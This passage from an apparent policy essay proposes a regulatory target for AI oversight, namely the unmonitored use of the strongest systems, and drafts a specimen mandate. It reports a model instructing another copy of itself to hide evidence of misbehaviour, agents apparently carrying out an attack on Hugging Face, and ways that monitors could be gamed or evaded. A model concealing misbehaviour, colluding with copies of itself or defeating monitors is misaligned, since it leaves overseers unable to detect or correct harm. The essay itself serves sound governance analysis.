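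AI also creates a measurement problem that inflation doesn't have, because the system that causes an incident may help to conceal it. OpenAI told METR about cases where GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. If future models were seen misbehaving much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that models are safer or just better at hiding what they do.

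### Who can use the strongest systems unobserved?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of a different danger, that a few people could use AI to seize power. A person who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so the head of a company or a government might need far fewer people to cooperate, particularly if nobody else had systems as capable. Preventing this means limiting what a few insiders can secretly do with the most capable systems.

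For example, a legislature could set a target of zero for the number of people who can use a company's most capable system without anyone outside their own team seeing what they do. Inspectors could check permissions and usage records every quarter, and the overseer could order the company to close any gap they found.

This target comes closest to passing the four tests, but it covers only part of the danger, because a fully recorded system can still make a disastrous mistake. The count would also have to include outsiders with special access, such as METR, which received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

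The candidates compare as follows:

| Possible target | Could someone else measure it? | How often? | Would the public understand it? | Could the overseer move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Only by modelling | Whenever experts update their models | Yes | Probably, but nobody could see by how much |
| Models above a capability threshold without safeguards | Yes, if testers agree on a method | With each new model | Partly | Yes, by blocking them |
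| Yearly rise in a capability index | Yes, for models that outsiders can test | Several times a year | Hardly | Partly, by imposing delays |
| Serious incidents | Only if companies report them or inspectors find them | Monthly | Yes | Partly |
| Unobserved use of the strongest systems | Yes, with access to records | Quarterly | Mostly | Yes, within its own country |

### A specimen mandate

A law could combine the last candidate with a yearly remit and an open letter, like those of the Bank of England. The following text is invented to show what such a mandate might look like, and its figures have no scientific basis:

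1. The Authority's primary objective is to ensure that people independent of the user monitor every covered AI system whenever it runs.
2. Subject to that, the Authority shall support the development and use of beneficial AI.
3. Each year the minister shall publish a remit that lists the covered systems, defines adequate monitoring and sets the largest permitted share of unmonitored computing time. The remit takes effect when Parliament approves it.
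4. The national statistics office shall measure that share and publish it every quarter.
5. If the share exceeds five times the permitted level, or if an outsider discovers a serious incident before the developer reports it, the head of the Authority shall write an open letter to the minister and a named committee of Parliament within 14 days. The letter shall explain the cause, the remedy and when the Authority expects to meet its target again.

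Suppose the first remit permits an unmonitored share of 0.1 per cent. The statistics office would compare the monitoring records with the hours of computing that data centres supplied to covered systems. If data centres supplied 10 million hours and the records covered only 9.97 million, the unmonitored share would be at least 0.3 per cent. The Authority would have missed its target, but its head would not yet have to write a letter.

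Inspectors would also need to check that someone had really monitored the recorded hours. If they chose 3,000 of those hours at random and found adequate monitoring in all of them, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 3/3,000 of the recorded hours, or 0.1 per cent, lacked it. By the same calculation, confirming a catastrophe ceiling would take 30,000 years, but inspectors can check 3,000 hours in a quarter.

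The letter's second trigger applies only when an outsider finds the problem first, so it doesn't penalise the Authority for persuading companies to report more. It would have applied in July 2026, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The primary target might have missed the attack entirely. The test had left records, since METR could later count the agents' messages, but they didn't stop the attack. The remit would therefore have to define monitoring as the ability to notice and interrupt dangerous behaviour, which is much harder to verify than whether a record exists.

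### How people would get round it

Developers would first try to get around the list of covered systems. If the list used a capability threshold, a company could build a model just below it, or use a covered model to train a smaller one that was nearly as good. Thomas anticipated this kind of avoidance in his plan for an industry-funded regulator. Under his plan, a government agency would set the boundary, because established companies would want to draw it to their own advantage, and the agency could add companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid it.

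Monitoring could also become a formality. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies would use other AI systems to monitor them. A monitor that rarely raised an alarm would be cheap and would satisfy an inspector who checked only that it was running. Inspectors could secretly insert examples of forbidden behaviour and count how many the monitor caught. But developers might train their monitors to recognise the inspectors' examples, an instance of Goodhart's law.

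The Authority's officials could meet their target by refusing to let covered systems run, since there would then be no computing time to go unmonitored. Britain's old inflation aim of "2 per cent or less" had a similar flaw, because very low inflation also met it. A symmetric target fixed that, but nobody wants a minimum amount of unmonitored AI. The duty to support beneficial AI would restrain the officials only weakly, because it has no numerical target. Parliament could publish how long the Authority takes to approve systems, though that would reward speed, as the deadline in the American AI Security Act would.

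A minister could make the numbers look better by narrowing the definition of monitoring. She could also exempt the armed forces or her own office on grounds of national security, which would leave out some of the users who most worry Davidson and his colleagues. Parliament's vote on the remit offers some protection, but it would offer little if the governing party were loyal to the person seeking the exemption. The Act itself could forbid exemptions for government users and instead let judges or members of opposition parties monitor them in secret.

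The hardest problem to fix is the neglect of dangers outside the target. An Authority that Parliament judges by unmonitored hours will put its best staff on monitoring, and may miss a danger in a system that is fully monitored or too small for the list. A separate committee, like the Bank of England's committee for financial stability, could look for such dangers and publish what it found. Parliament would again find it hard to judge that committee's work, because a year without discoveries could mean there was nothing to find or nobody had looked hard enough.
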